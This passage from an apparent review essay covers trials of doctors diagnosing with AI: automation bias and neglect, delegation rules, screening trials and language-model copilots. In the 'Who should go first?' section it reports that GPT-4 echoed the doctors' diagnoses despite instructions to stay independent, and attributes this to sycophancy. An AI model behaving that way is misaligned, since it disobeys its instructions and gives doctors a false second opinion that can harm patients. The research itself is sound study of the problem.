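If radiologists combine the two opinions badly, a hospital could avoid asking them to. Agarwal and colleagues worked out a delegation rule that looks at the AI's prediction and then gives the case to the AI alone, to a radiologist who can see the prediction, or to a radiologist who can't. It picks the option with the lowest total cost:

total cost = *m* × *V* + *C*

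*V* is the expected harm from errors, counted in missed diagnoses, and *m* is the dollar cost of one miss. *C* is the cost of the radiologist's time, set at $10 per patient, or zero if the AI decides alone.

The rule for dividing cases between radiologists and the AI seldom shows radiologists the AI's prediction. When the AI is confident that an abnormality is absent, its advice improves the radiologist's judgement, but the AI alone does better still. When the AI is uncertain, radiologists do better without its advice. For cloudy areas in the lungs, the AI should decide almost every case if a miss costs less than $100. If a miss is costly enough, radiologists should read 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the prediction. Missing a serious lung disease surely costs more than $100, so a hospital would probably want an arrangement closer to the second.

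An unaided radiologist took 2.8 minutes per patient and made errors equivalent to 12.4 misses per 100 cases. The version of the rule that minimises errors would reduce the harm from these errors and save $4.90 of the $10. Because it brings in a radiologist only where that reduces the expected harm, it would also do better than the AI alone, and so achieve synergy without anyone having to combine two opinions.

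These gains come from recombining the experiment's readings, and nobody has yet obtained them in a clinic. The rule handles one abnormality at a time, but the AI's predictions may be confident for a patient's lungs and uncertain for the heart. Radiologists who received only the uncertain cases would soon notice and might read them differently. The AI is an academic model from 2019, and a better one would presumably handle more of the cases.

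The rule also works around radiologists' mistake in combining the evidence, which they might learn to avoid. If they did, the best rule would have many more of them use the AI's predictions. Alternatively, the radiologist could enter her own probability and let software combine it with the AI's prediction, as the formula with the AUC of 0.88 did. She might then exaggerate her probability to sway the result, a problem that the researchers leave for later work.

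Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers, has since written an editorial with the cardiologist Eric Topol, arguing for separating the roles of AI and radiologists more clearly. Rajpurkar told RSNA (2025), the radiology society whose journal published the editorial, that the field was "stuck between distrust and dependence".

### When doctors follow bad advice

The radiologists discussed so far mostly relied on AI too little, but *Automation Bias in Mammography*, by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, describes radiologists who relied on it too much. In the 2023 experiment, 27 radiologists graded mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. With each mammogram, they saw a grade that the researchers had chosen but presented as an AI's. The first ten grades were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

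| Radiologists | Correct grades when the advice was right | Correct grades when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) reports that even very experienced radiologists, who had worked for more than 15 years on average, gave many more wrong grades when the AI's advice was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow the AI when it suggested too high a grade.

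The radiologists never graded the mammograms without advice, so the drop doesn't measure the harm from wrong advice. Part of it may come from correct advice helping them. Sánchez adds that real systems make far fewer errors than 12 in 40, and no patient's care depended on the answers. The experiment is good evidence that wrong advice can mislead radiologists, but it doesn't show how often this happens in a clinic.

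Doctors may be misled as easily by people as by AI. Sánchez describes another experiment in which doctors received the same wrong advice, supposedly from either an AI or a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases.

Experience protected radiologists more fully from the AI's errors in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a study of nine people looking for bulges in the brain's arteries. On scans where the AI marked a harmless feature, inexperienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable without the AI but only 23.3% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable both with and without it. Each group gave only 30 such ratings with the AI and 30 without it, so the exact pattern may not hold up.

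An AI can also mislead by failing to mark a cancer. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a study in which ten people read 60 mammograms, then read them again six weeks later with a commercial AI. For cancers that the AI missed, the median share they caught fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. Eye tracking showed that they also looked at these images slightly less intently. Missing these cancers is the same error of omission that Skitka's students made when their computer aid failed to announce an event.

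False marks had the opposite effect. Readers correctly dismissed 39% of the healthy women's mammograms that the AI had wrongly marked, compared with 21% when they read them without AI. The researchers suggest that manufacturers should focus on reducing missed cancers, since people can reject false marks. But mammograms with four or more marks took 34 seconds to read, against 25 seconds for those with none, so an AI that marked everything would slow readers down. The researchers had also put far more AI errors in the test set than a reader would see in a real screening programme.

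### Under time pressure

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 experts in pathology, the study of diseased tissue. The experts estimated what percentage of the cells in each of 20 images were tumour cells. After a two-week break, they did so again, this time with an AI's estimate shown to them. In each round, they made half of their estimates under a ten-second countdown.

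The AI reduced the experts' average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. One kind of DNA test needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, so the researchers also checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of that threshold. In 67 of the 560 estimates made with AI, the expert's first estimate was on the opposite side of the threshold from the AI's, and the expert then switched to the AI's side. These switches corrected 29 mistakes but introduced 38.

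The 38 cases are 7% of the 560 estimates, a share the researchers call the automation bias rate. The rate is low partly because the 560 include every case in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. The 38 may include changes that the AI didn't cause, because a person who estimates the same image twice will sometimes cross the 25% line without any advice. A group that repeated the task without the AI would have shown how often this happens.

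The rate was 7% with and without the countdown. When experts followed wrong advice, their final estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it, but there were only 19 such cases in each condition and they varied widely, so the difference could be chance. There is stronger evidence that experts moved more towards the AI's estimate when they were short of time. In a statistical model of their final estimates, the weight on the AI's estimate was 0.41 without the countdown and 0.48 with it, while the weight on their own first estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

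### Too little trust and too much

One habit can make doctors both neglect AI and be biased towards it. Suppose a doctor and an AI disagree about 100 patients, and the AI is right about 70 of them. The doctor can't tell which 70, and gives way half the time at random. She rejects the AI's advice on 35 of the 70 patients it is right about, which is neglect, and accepts it on 15 of the 30 it is wrong about, which is bias. She is therefore right about 50 patients, but would have been right about 70 if she had always followed the AI.

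A researcher who studied only the 30 patients the AI got wrong would find that the doctor gave up the right answer for half of them, and would report automation bias. A researcher who compared the doctor's results with the best possible use of the AI would report automation neglect. Both would be correct about what they had measured, and both problems arise because the doctor can't tell good advice from bad.

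The radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study also made both errors, rejecting correct advice and following wrong advice. When the advice was right, they still gave the wrong grade to about a fifth of the mammograms, so they must have rejected a correct suggestion each time. Rosbach and colleagues' experts gave the AI's estimate slightly less weight than their own first estimate, but they still abandoned 38 correct answers because of its advice.

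The settings also differ in ways that probably matter. Dratsch and colleagues gave their radiologists a run of correct answers, followed by definite grades that were often wrong. Agarwal and colleagues showed an AI's real probabilities, so radiologists could see when it was uncertain. But the form of the advice can't fully explain the difference, since *Learning from an Unknown DGP* found that people also neglected advice given in words.

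Experienced doctors resist more of the AI's bad advice, but if they do this by resisting all of its advice, they also miss out on the good advice. Feedback on their overrides could correct this, but it is hard to give for chest X-rays because hospitals would have to pay more experts to judge whether the doctor or the AI was right.

### Letting AI decide how many people look

The Swedish screening trial mentioned earlier, MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), used AI mainly to decide how many radiologists would read each mammogram. It randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI support. In the AI group, a commercial system scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval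 cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

This differs from Agarwal and colleagues' rule because a person still read every image. The AI affected how many people read each image and where they looked, but radiologists made the final decision.

In earlier results, AI-supported screening detected more cancers with 44% less reading, but it was unclear whether it also missed dangerous ones. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) answered this in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* by counting interval cancers. Doctors diagnose these cancers, which tend to be more aggressive, after a normal screening result and before the next round, or within two years.

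| | AI-supported screening | Standard screening |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whom screening picked up, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom it cleared.

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other group. Headlines reported this as a 12% fall, but the difference is 11 women and is not statistically significant. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the data are compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. If the two methods were equally good, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about four times in ten.

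The trial did meet its preset criterion, which counted AI support as no worse if a rise of 20% or more could be ruled out. The upper limit was 18%, just below that threshold. Being no worse is valuable for a method that saves almost half of the reading. Interval cancers in the AI group were also less often invasive (75 against 89) and less often of the more aggressive types (43 against 59), but Gommers and colleagues present these counts only as description.

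The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but nearly all of it came from extra cancers found at screening. Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, and another 1.55 appeared later (interval cancers), so it found 80.5% of the total. Standard screening found 5.0 out of about 6.8. Interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000, so most of the 1.4 extra cancers found with AI would not have become apparent within two years.

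Some of these cancers would have become dangerous later, and finding them early could save lives. Others might never have caused illness, so the women would have been treated unnecessarily. Sánchez notes that the trial didn't measure deaths from breast cancer or this kind of overdiagnosis. How many unnecessary treatments to accept for each death prevented depends on values, and the women who are screened have the strongest claim to decide.

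The trial can't show synergy, because it compared two ways of organising radiologists and no group had its mammograms read by the AI alone. It also can't show which part of the AI support produced the results, since the same women's scans got both the sorting and the marks. A single radiologist without any marks might have done nearly as well on the low-risk mammograms. An AI-only group is plausible in screening. Sánchez describes a trial of 900 people with diabetes in which an AI looked for eye damage without a specialist checking its results, and reached a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%.

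Sorting puts more cancers than usual in the high-risk pile of mammograms, and *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* warns that this may subconsciously change how readily a radiologist raises an alarm. The AI's marks could also lead radiologists to skim images on which it had marked nothing, as in the eye-tracking study. The overall results suggest that the benefits outweighed any such harm, at least in Sweden. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist in Barcelona, points out in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026) that the trial covered one country, one AI system and radiologists with moderate to high experience.

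### What happens when the AI is switched off

All these results describe doctors working with AI. In the colonoscopy study mentioned earlier, published in August 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues examined how well doctors do without AI once they are used to having it. The AI marks possible adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. It helps while it is on. In a randomised trial of 685 patients cited by Sánchez, it raised the share of examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%.

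Budzyń and colleagues studied only colonoscopies done without AI, at four Polish centres that had introduced it. All 19 doctors were experienced. Detection fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the AI arrived to 22.4% of 648 in the three months after. The confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. HMP Global Learning Network reports that the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for differences such as the patients' age and sex.

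According to Scimex, a comment published with the study called it the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling. Others were more cautious. Catherine Menon, a computer scientist at the University of Hertfordshire, said only that the data "might potentially indicate" deskilling (Science Media Centre, *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*). Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned against concluding that AI alone had caused the fall in detection (Science Media Centre Spain, *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills*, 2025).

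The critics have a good case. The researchers didn't randomly assign anyone to use AI, and the two periods covered different months and different patients. Patients who had colonoscopies without AI after it was introduced may have had fewer growths to find because of differences that age and sex don't capture. Even if the AI was responsible, the doctors may have become less vigilant rather than less skilled, which could be quicker to reverse.

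The possible loss of skill still deserves attention because, as Bainbridge warned, people need their skill most when the system fails. It would also matter when a patient went to a clinic without the AI. Delegating straightforward X-rays to AI might carry a similar risk, since radiologists would get less practice at recognising a normal chest. A better study would introduce AI at different clinics in a random order and keep measuring unaided detection for a year or more. It could then separate the effect of AI from seasonal effects and show whether detection recovers once doctors practise without AI.

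## Physicians diagnosing with language models

A radiologist and an image-reading AI start from the same X-ray, so the AI's advice often repeats what the radiologist has already seen. A doctor and a language model have less information in common. The model was trained on more medical text than any doctor could read, including descriptions of diseases that most doctors never see. But its only information about the patient is what someone gives it, so the doctor has to notice a drooping eyelid, feel the abdomen and decide what to ask next.

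A language model that can recall more diseases than a doctor should be useful, because doctors can't diagnose a disease they don't think of. The early trials tested this with written cases, in which someone had already questioned and examined the patient.

### Why access to a model didn't help much

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo et al., 2024) reports an experiment from late 2023 in which 50 American physicians had an hour to work through up to six cases. All of them could use their usual resources, such as Google and medical reference sites, and half could also use GPT-4. The cases came from real patients and included the history, examination findings and laboratory results. They had never been published, so the model could not have learned the answers in training.

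For each case, the doctors listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed up to three next steps. Graders scored every part without knowing who had written the answer. The scores therefore measure the quality of the reasoning as well as the final diagnosis.

The doctors' median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it. The estimated difference was 2 percentage points (confidence interval −4 to 8), so the trial didn't clearly show that the model helped doctors at all. GPT-4 alone had a median of 92%. The researchers estimated that it scored 16 points higher than the doctors without AI, but they ran it only three times and the confidence interval is wide (2 to 30).

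The researchers suggested that the doctors didn't know how to word their requests to the model. The researchers had refined their own wording through repeated trials, while the doctors got no training. More than half of the doctors used such models less than once a month, if at all. Those who used them more often did gain 5 points, but that gain could easily be due to chance.

A British replication suggests a simpler problem, that doctors often don't consult the model. Healy and colleagues had 22 physicians answer questions on four cases, two of them with a language model. The model did help this time, raising scores from 66.3% to 73.7%, but doctors using it still scored 21 points lower than the model alone. According to the logs, they had put only 30% of the case questions to it.

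People usually look something up when they notice a gap in their knowledge, but a doctor who has settled on the wrong diagnosis may not notice one. She might ask whether a drug is safe for the disease she has in mind and get a correct answer that gives her no reason to consider a different disease.

Physicians do change their minds when shown advice they didn't ask for. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) showed 50 physicians a video of an actor describing chest pain. The physicians answered four questions about the patient and could revise each answer after getting help from GPT-4. For the first two questions, the researchers showed them a prepared response. Accuracy rose from 47% to 65% among physicians who saw a white man play the patient, and from 63% to 80% among those who saw a Black woman.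 Much of the gain came from the first question, where only 12% had initially chosen to give full-dose aspirin and send the patient to the emergency department.

This was a single case, and no group reconsidered its answers without AI. The doctors had to read the patient's heart trace themselves, but GPT-4 could handle only text at the time, so the researchers described the abnormality to it in words. They doubt this explains the result, because the patient's risk category would have been the same without that information. Still, "AI alone" in these trials means an AI working from a description that a person prepared.

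### Two opinions and a comparison

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) designed a system that didn't depend on doctors thinking of the right question. They gave GPT-4 instructions for working with a doctor, without training the model further, and tested it with 70 clinicians using the 2024 trial's cases and scoring. Each doctor pasted the whole case into the system. The doctor and the AI each assessed it, and then the AI could show where they agreed and disagreed and briefly critique each diagnosis. The doctor could discuss the case with the AI before submitting a final answer.

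One group of 27 doctors saw the AI's assessment before giving their own, and the other 43 answered first. The first group scored 85%. The second group scored 75% on their initial answers and 82% after seeing the AI's assessment. The AI alone averaged 87%, which was not statistically distinguishable from the assisted doctors' scores. A trial of this size can easily miss a difference of a few points, so the result doesn't show that the doctors matched the AI. It also gives no sign of synergy, since neither group outscored the AI alone.

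Everett and colleagues credit the collaborative design for the improvement on the 2024 trial, since the AI's own score had hardly changed. That is plausible, but they had no comparison group using ordinary ChatGPT. Their doctors were also more used to AI: 39% used it every week, compared with 16% in the earlier trial. Pasting in the whole case would also have fixed the problem that Healy and colleagues found, whatever the AI did next. Of the 43 doctors who answered first, 14 typed nothing to the AI beyond what the procedure required, yet all 14 changed an answer after seeing its assessment, so at least for them, seeing the AI's full opinion was enough to prompt a change.

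### Who should go first?

There was no clear difference between the two groups' overall scores. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, doctors who saw the AI's output first scored 8.9 points higher (confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

This may be an effect of anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first opinion one sees. Anchoring on the AI mostly helped in this trial because the AI was better than the doctors, but with a worse AI it would do harm. Even this AI sometimes misled doctors. Among those who answered first, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps fell in 12 cases after they saw the AI's view, though they rose in 52.

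The AI also anchored on the doctors' diagnoses. Everett and colleagues checked 58 cases to see whether the AI's list, which was meant to be independent, included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses. The list did in 48% of cases when the AI went second, but in only 3% when the AI went first. The AI had been told to disregard the doctor's answers. Language models tend to agree with their users. Developers can unintentionally encourage this tendency, called sycophancy, by training models to produce answers that people rate highly.

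A second opinion is much less useful if it partly copies the first. The doctor may take the agreement as confirmation and, like the radiologists, count the same evidence twice. Software could avoid this by having the AI assess the case before it receives the doctor's answer, then hiding the result until the doctor has committed to a view.

### When the advice is wrong

When an AI is usually right, doctors have few chances to show whether they can catch its mistakes, so some researchers plant errors. Sánchez thinks fluent, assured writing can suggest more confidence than an answer deserves, and raised the concern that language models could therefore make automation bias worse. None of the studies in Sánchez's review had tested this directly.

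*When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes an experiment by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its answers. Each worked through six written cases with an AI available. For half the doctors, three of the six suggestions contained deliberate errors. In one case, a woman had drooping eyelids, weakness that worsened during the day and antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a treatable disorder that disrupts nerve signals to the muscles. The AI suggested ALS, a fatal nerve disease, and cited in support an electrical muscle test that was not in the case the doctors had received.

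Doctors with the flawed advice scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for those with accurate advice. If the whole difference came from the three affected cases, scores on those cases were about 23 points lower. Bihorac points out that the experiment can't show whether the course helped, since everyone took it. It also had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the flawed advice was worse than no advice.

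An earlier American experiment made that comparison, though with AI predictions based on chest X-rays. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) asked 457 clinicians to find the cause of patients' acute respiratory failure. Bihorac reports that when clinicians saw predictions from a systematically biased AI, their accuracy fell 11.3 points below their unaided level. When they were also shown which parts of the X-ray the AI had used, accuracy still fell by about nine points, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, while an AI without the deliberate bias, shown with the same kind of explanation, raised it by more than four. Radiologists grading mammograms had also followed wrong AI suggestions.

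### Learning from patients who contradict the AI

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether doctors notice a bad AI system once they see what happens to their patients. They ran two online experiments with 223 people who said they were physicians. Each participant treated 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. The participant chose whether to give each patient the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

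The labels had no bearing on recovery in either experiment. In the first, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so it had no effect. At the end, the doctors rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the difference between the two recovery rates, which was 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

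| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled less sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| Useful drug: share treated | 89% | 56% |
| Useful drug: rated effectiveness (correct answer 50) | 69.5 | 51 |
| Useless drug: share treated | 78% | 37% |
| Useless drug: rated effectiveness (correct answer 0) | 67.6 | 47.2 |

The doctors' own choices limited the evidence they saw. In the second experiment, they treated an average of about 23 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients, and about 16 of those recovered, which looks like success. They left only six or seven untreated, too few to show clearly that untreated patients recovered just as often. But this can't be the whole explanation, because they left about 19 of the "less sensitive" patients untreated, enough for a reasonable comparison, and still rated the useless drug at 47.

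Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that trusting a label can be sensible when a doctor knows nothing about the disease or the drug. They also did not warn the doctors that the system was experimental. This could excuse the doctors' early treatment choices, but it is a weaker excuse for their ratings after 60 patients. The experiments don't show that labels from an AI are especially persuasive, because no group saw the same labels from another source. An earlier experiment, which had no professional doctors and did not explicitly describe the labels as coming from an AI, gave similar results.

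### Different ways to explain an answer

A language model can give its reasons in ordinary language, which might help a doctor decide whether to believe it. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) compared three formats for GPT-4's answers. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 published cases, each with a short history and at least one scan. One group had no AI. Each of the other three groups saw one format, which was either a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with a short justification for each, or step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis.

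| What the radiologists saw | AI's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little explanation | 75% | 5.0 points | 25% to 31% |
| Ranked list of five | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 points | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. The list did worst, which is surprising because doctors routinely make such lists to avoid settling on one diagnosis too soon. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, so doctors stop considering others.

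The researchers conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors judge whether the AI is right, but the evidence for this is mixed. Asking for the reasoning also made the AI more accurate, so the radiologists who saw it had better advice. Their advantage remained when the researchers adjusted for this, but it was no longer statistically significant when they looked only at cases where the AI was right in all three formats or wrong in all three. The radiologists also don't seem to have checked the steps very closely. When the AI reached the right diagnosis through faulty reasoning, they accepted it 94% of the time, compared with 91% when the reasoning was sound. The AI alone did better than every group of radiologists.

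### Committing to an answer first

The best-known remedy for relying on AI too much is cognitive forcing, which makes people think through a case before the AI can influence them. The simplest version requires them to record their own answer before they see the AI's. Having their own reasons to weigh against its advice should help them spot its mistakes more quickly.

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested this with an AI that gradually failed. The AI classified recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. It wasn't a language model, but doctors who oversee one face the same problem. The 48 participants, 18 of them final-year medical students, judged 40 recordings in four blocks of ten. They had read that the AI was 96% accurate, but it was right 90% of the time in the first block,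 60% in the second, 50% in the third and never in the fourth. In the fourth block, the sound and its picture on the screen also came from different recordings, as an extra clue that something was wrong.

Half of the participants saw the AI's answer first. The other half recorded their own answer, saw the AI's and could then revise.

In the first block, the participants were right 81% of the time after seeing the AI's answer, less often than the AI itself. This fell to 58% by the last block, where the AI was always wrong. Since there were only two possible answers, they still accepted its advice 42% of the time. Those who had committed to an answer before seeing the AI's did worse in this block than the others (52% correct compared with 65%). Their first answers had stayed about as accurate as before, so they were giving up correct answers for the AI's wrong ones.

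Only six of the 48 mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 said so when asked directly. Their confidence in their own judgement fell faster than their trust in the AI. When they kept disagreeing with the AI, many apparently concluded that they were the ones making mistakes. The AI's advertised accuracy of 96% may have encouraged this.

Committing to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer ensures that a doctor forms her own opinion, but it doesn't help her judge which of the two is better. All seven medical studies analysed by Campagner and colleagues also asked for a first judgement, and the teams in four of them still did worse than the AI alone. Schlicker and colleagues suggest, however, that committing first may preserve doctors' unaided skill. A hospital could also store every first answer beside the AI's, and would then see disagreements rise if the AI began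 to fail, even if no individual doctor noticed.

Real failures may be subtler than a fall to zero within 40 recordings, or they may be intermittent. A doctor on a ward would also have other information about the patient, which should make some errors easier to catch, but would have less time and quiet to check for them.

### When the doctor has to ask the questions

Diagnosing from a written case leaves out much of a doctor's job, because somebody else has already decided which facts were worth recording. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), thirteen Spanish family doctors had to gather the facts themselves. They held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, played by a language model that answered only what the doctors asked. In some consultations, a separate AI listened and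 displayed possible diagnoses, questions to ask and examinations to carry out.

The correct diagnosis was among the doctors' top three in 74.6% of consultations with the AI and 62.3% without it. The improvement in the doctors' first choice was smaller and could be due to chance. When the AI favoured a wrong diagnosis, doctors who could see that diagnosis gave it themselves in 55.8% of cases, compared with 38.8% for doctors who couldn't. That difference could also be due to chance, but automation bias would produce a difference in the same direction.

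The doctors without AI had no reference sources, which makes the AI look more useful than it would in ordinary practice. At least one author was also affiliated with the company that makes the system. But the kind of help tested is promising, because a model that suggests questions can lead the doctor to new facts, whereas one that comments on a finished case can only reinterpret the facts already collected.

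### Automatic checks in Kenyan clinics

Trials with real patients are much rarer. The largest one covered here was at Penda Health, which runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most consultations there are with clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree and often can't ask a senior colleague for advice.

*Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* describes the first version of Penda's AI assistant, in which clinicians pressed a button and chose among prompts for different kinds of feedback. The later version runs automatically. As the officer fills in the patient's record, GPT-4o reviews it and shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for a minor concern and red for a critical one. The officer can ignore the feedback. In an earlier study of about 40,000 visits, a nearly identical tool improved record-keeping and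 reduced errors in diagnosis and treatment.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, then tested whether patients did better. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the AI and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency care or suffering harm such as a missed diagnosis.

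Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. The two groups of officers saw different numbers of patients at each clinic. After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial doesn't establish a benefit. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of failures. They estimate the true effect at between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients.

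Most patients in primary care recover whatever the clinician does, which leaves little room for improvement. The officers also missed some of the benefit by not following the AI's advice. A panel of Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel thought the officers' response was unjustified in 716 of the 1,000. That looks like automation neglect, although some officers may have had good reasons that they didn't write down.

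Reviewers also rated the AI group's records higher for diagnosis, treatment plan and completeness. The higher ratings may not mean that care was better, because officers could copy the AI's suggestions into the record. Spending on antibiotics fell by $0.15 per patient, while running the AI cost $0.04.

*Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* reports that language models outscored clinicians in Kenya and Rwanda on written cases. The Penda trial shows that such scores do little to predict patients' health two weeks after a visit.

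### Faster answers, no more of them right

Prof. Valmed is a language model system that European regulators cleared for medical use in 2025. Johannes Knitza and colleagues tested it on three difficult rheumatology cases with 82 physicians in Germany and Norway, about a quarter of them rheumatologists. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) reports that doctors using Prof. Valmed averaged 94 seconds per case, compared with 206 for doctors using their usual resources. The first diagnosis was right in 33.3% of cases with Prof. Valmed and 35.0% with the usual resources.

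The system alone was also right 33.3% of the time, so it offered no great advantage. It did help the doctors who used it, since they had been right only 22% of the time before consulting it. But the other group did equally well by looking things up in the ordinary way, though more slowly.

Using the model also made doctors overconfident. Their average confidence rose from 39% to 57%, but only a third of their diagnoses were right. This could outweigh the benefit of saving two minutes, because a doctor who feels certain may not order the test that would reveal a mistake.

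Medical students gained far more from ChatGPT-4o in another rheumatology experiment, which used three cases. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports that 68 students got 77.5% of diagnoses right with the model and 32.4% without it. Students using the model also did better than the model alone, a rare example of synergy from people with little experience. They probably gained more because ChatGPT-4o was good at diagnosing the cases they were given. The cases and the AI differed from those in the Prof. Valmed trial, so the comparison doesn't show that students use AI better than doctors do.

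### Patients using the models themselves

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026) tested whether patients can make good use of a model's medical knowledge without a doctor. Each of 1,298 members of the public imagined being in a medical situation and said what might be wrong and what to do, for example whether to call an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three language models or any source they liked.

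Given the written scenarios directly, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than people using their own sources. The models alone chose the right course of action in 56.3% of cases, and people using them did so in fewer than 44.2%.

The researchers trace the problem to the conversations between people and models. Someone with a headache but no medical training may never mention a stiff neck because they don't realise it matters. They may also fail to pick the right suggestion from several. Doctors are better at both, and this is a large part of what they contribute when they work with a model. Most of the trials with doctors didn't measure this contribution, because the written case supplied it to everyone.

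### Does a doctor's review make the diagnosis worse?

In August 2026, the medical journal JAMA published an essay by the health policy scholar Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler and the investors and entrepreneurs Vinod and Neal Khosla. *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* argues that AI already equals or outperforms doctors at five tasks: gathering information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment according to guidelines and managing chronic disease. They say that when an AI is consistently better than people, it is also better than people and AI together, so having doctors correct it is "likely to worsen rather than improve AI performance". They expect AI to be ready to work alone on some of these tasks by 2030.

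The physician Vinay Prasad observed that the claim made many doctors furious, though he thought it entirely possible. It agrees with the pooled experiments, in which teams usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the person. In a 2024 trial, doctors with GPT-4 scored far below GPT-4 alone. But the doctors in Everett and colleagues' study came close to the AI's score using much the same model, so the size of the loss depends heavily on how doctors and the AI work together. The models in these trials are older and weaker than those available now, and a stronger AI leaves fewer errors for a doctor to correct.

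The heart-sound trial suggests thinking of review as insurance. While the AI was working well, human involvement reduced accuracy from 90% to 81%. When it failed completely, people raised accuracy from 0% to 58%. If those were the only two conditions, and the AI was in the failed state for a share *f* of cases, review would improve average accuracy when

58 × *f* > 9 × (1 − *f*)

or when *f* is above about 13%. No hospital would knowingly keep using an AI that failed so often. On these figures, then, asking a doctor to approve every answer is an expensive way to guard against a breakdown, and a hospital would do better to monitor the AI's performance across all its patients. The calculation counts every mistake equally, though, and doctors might be better at catching the dangerous ones.

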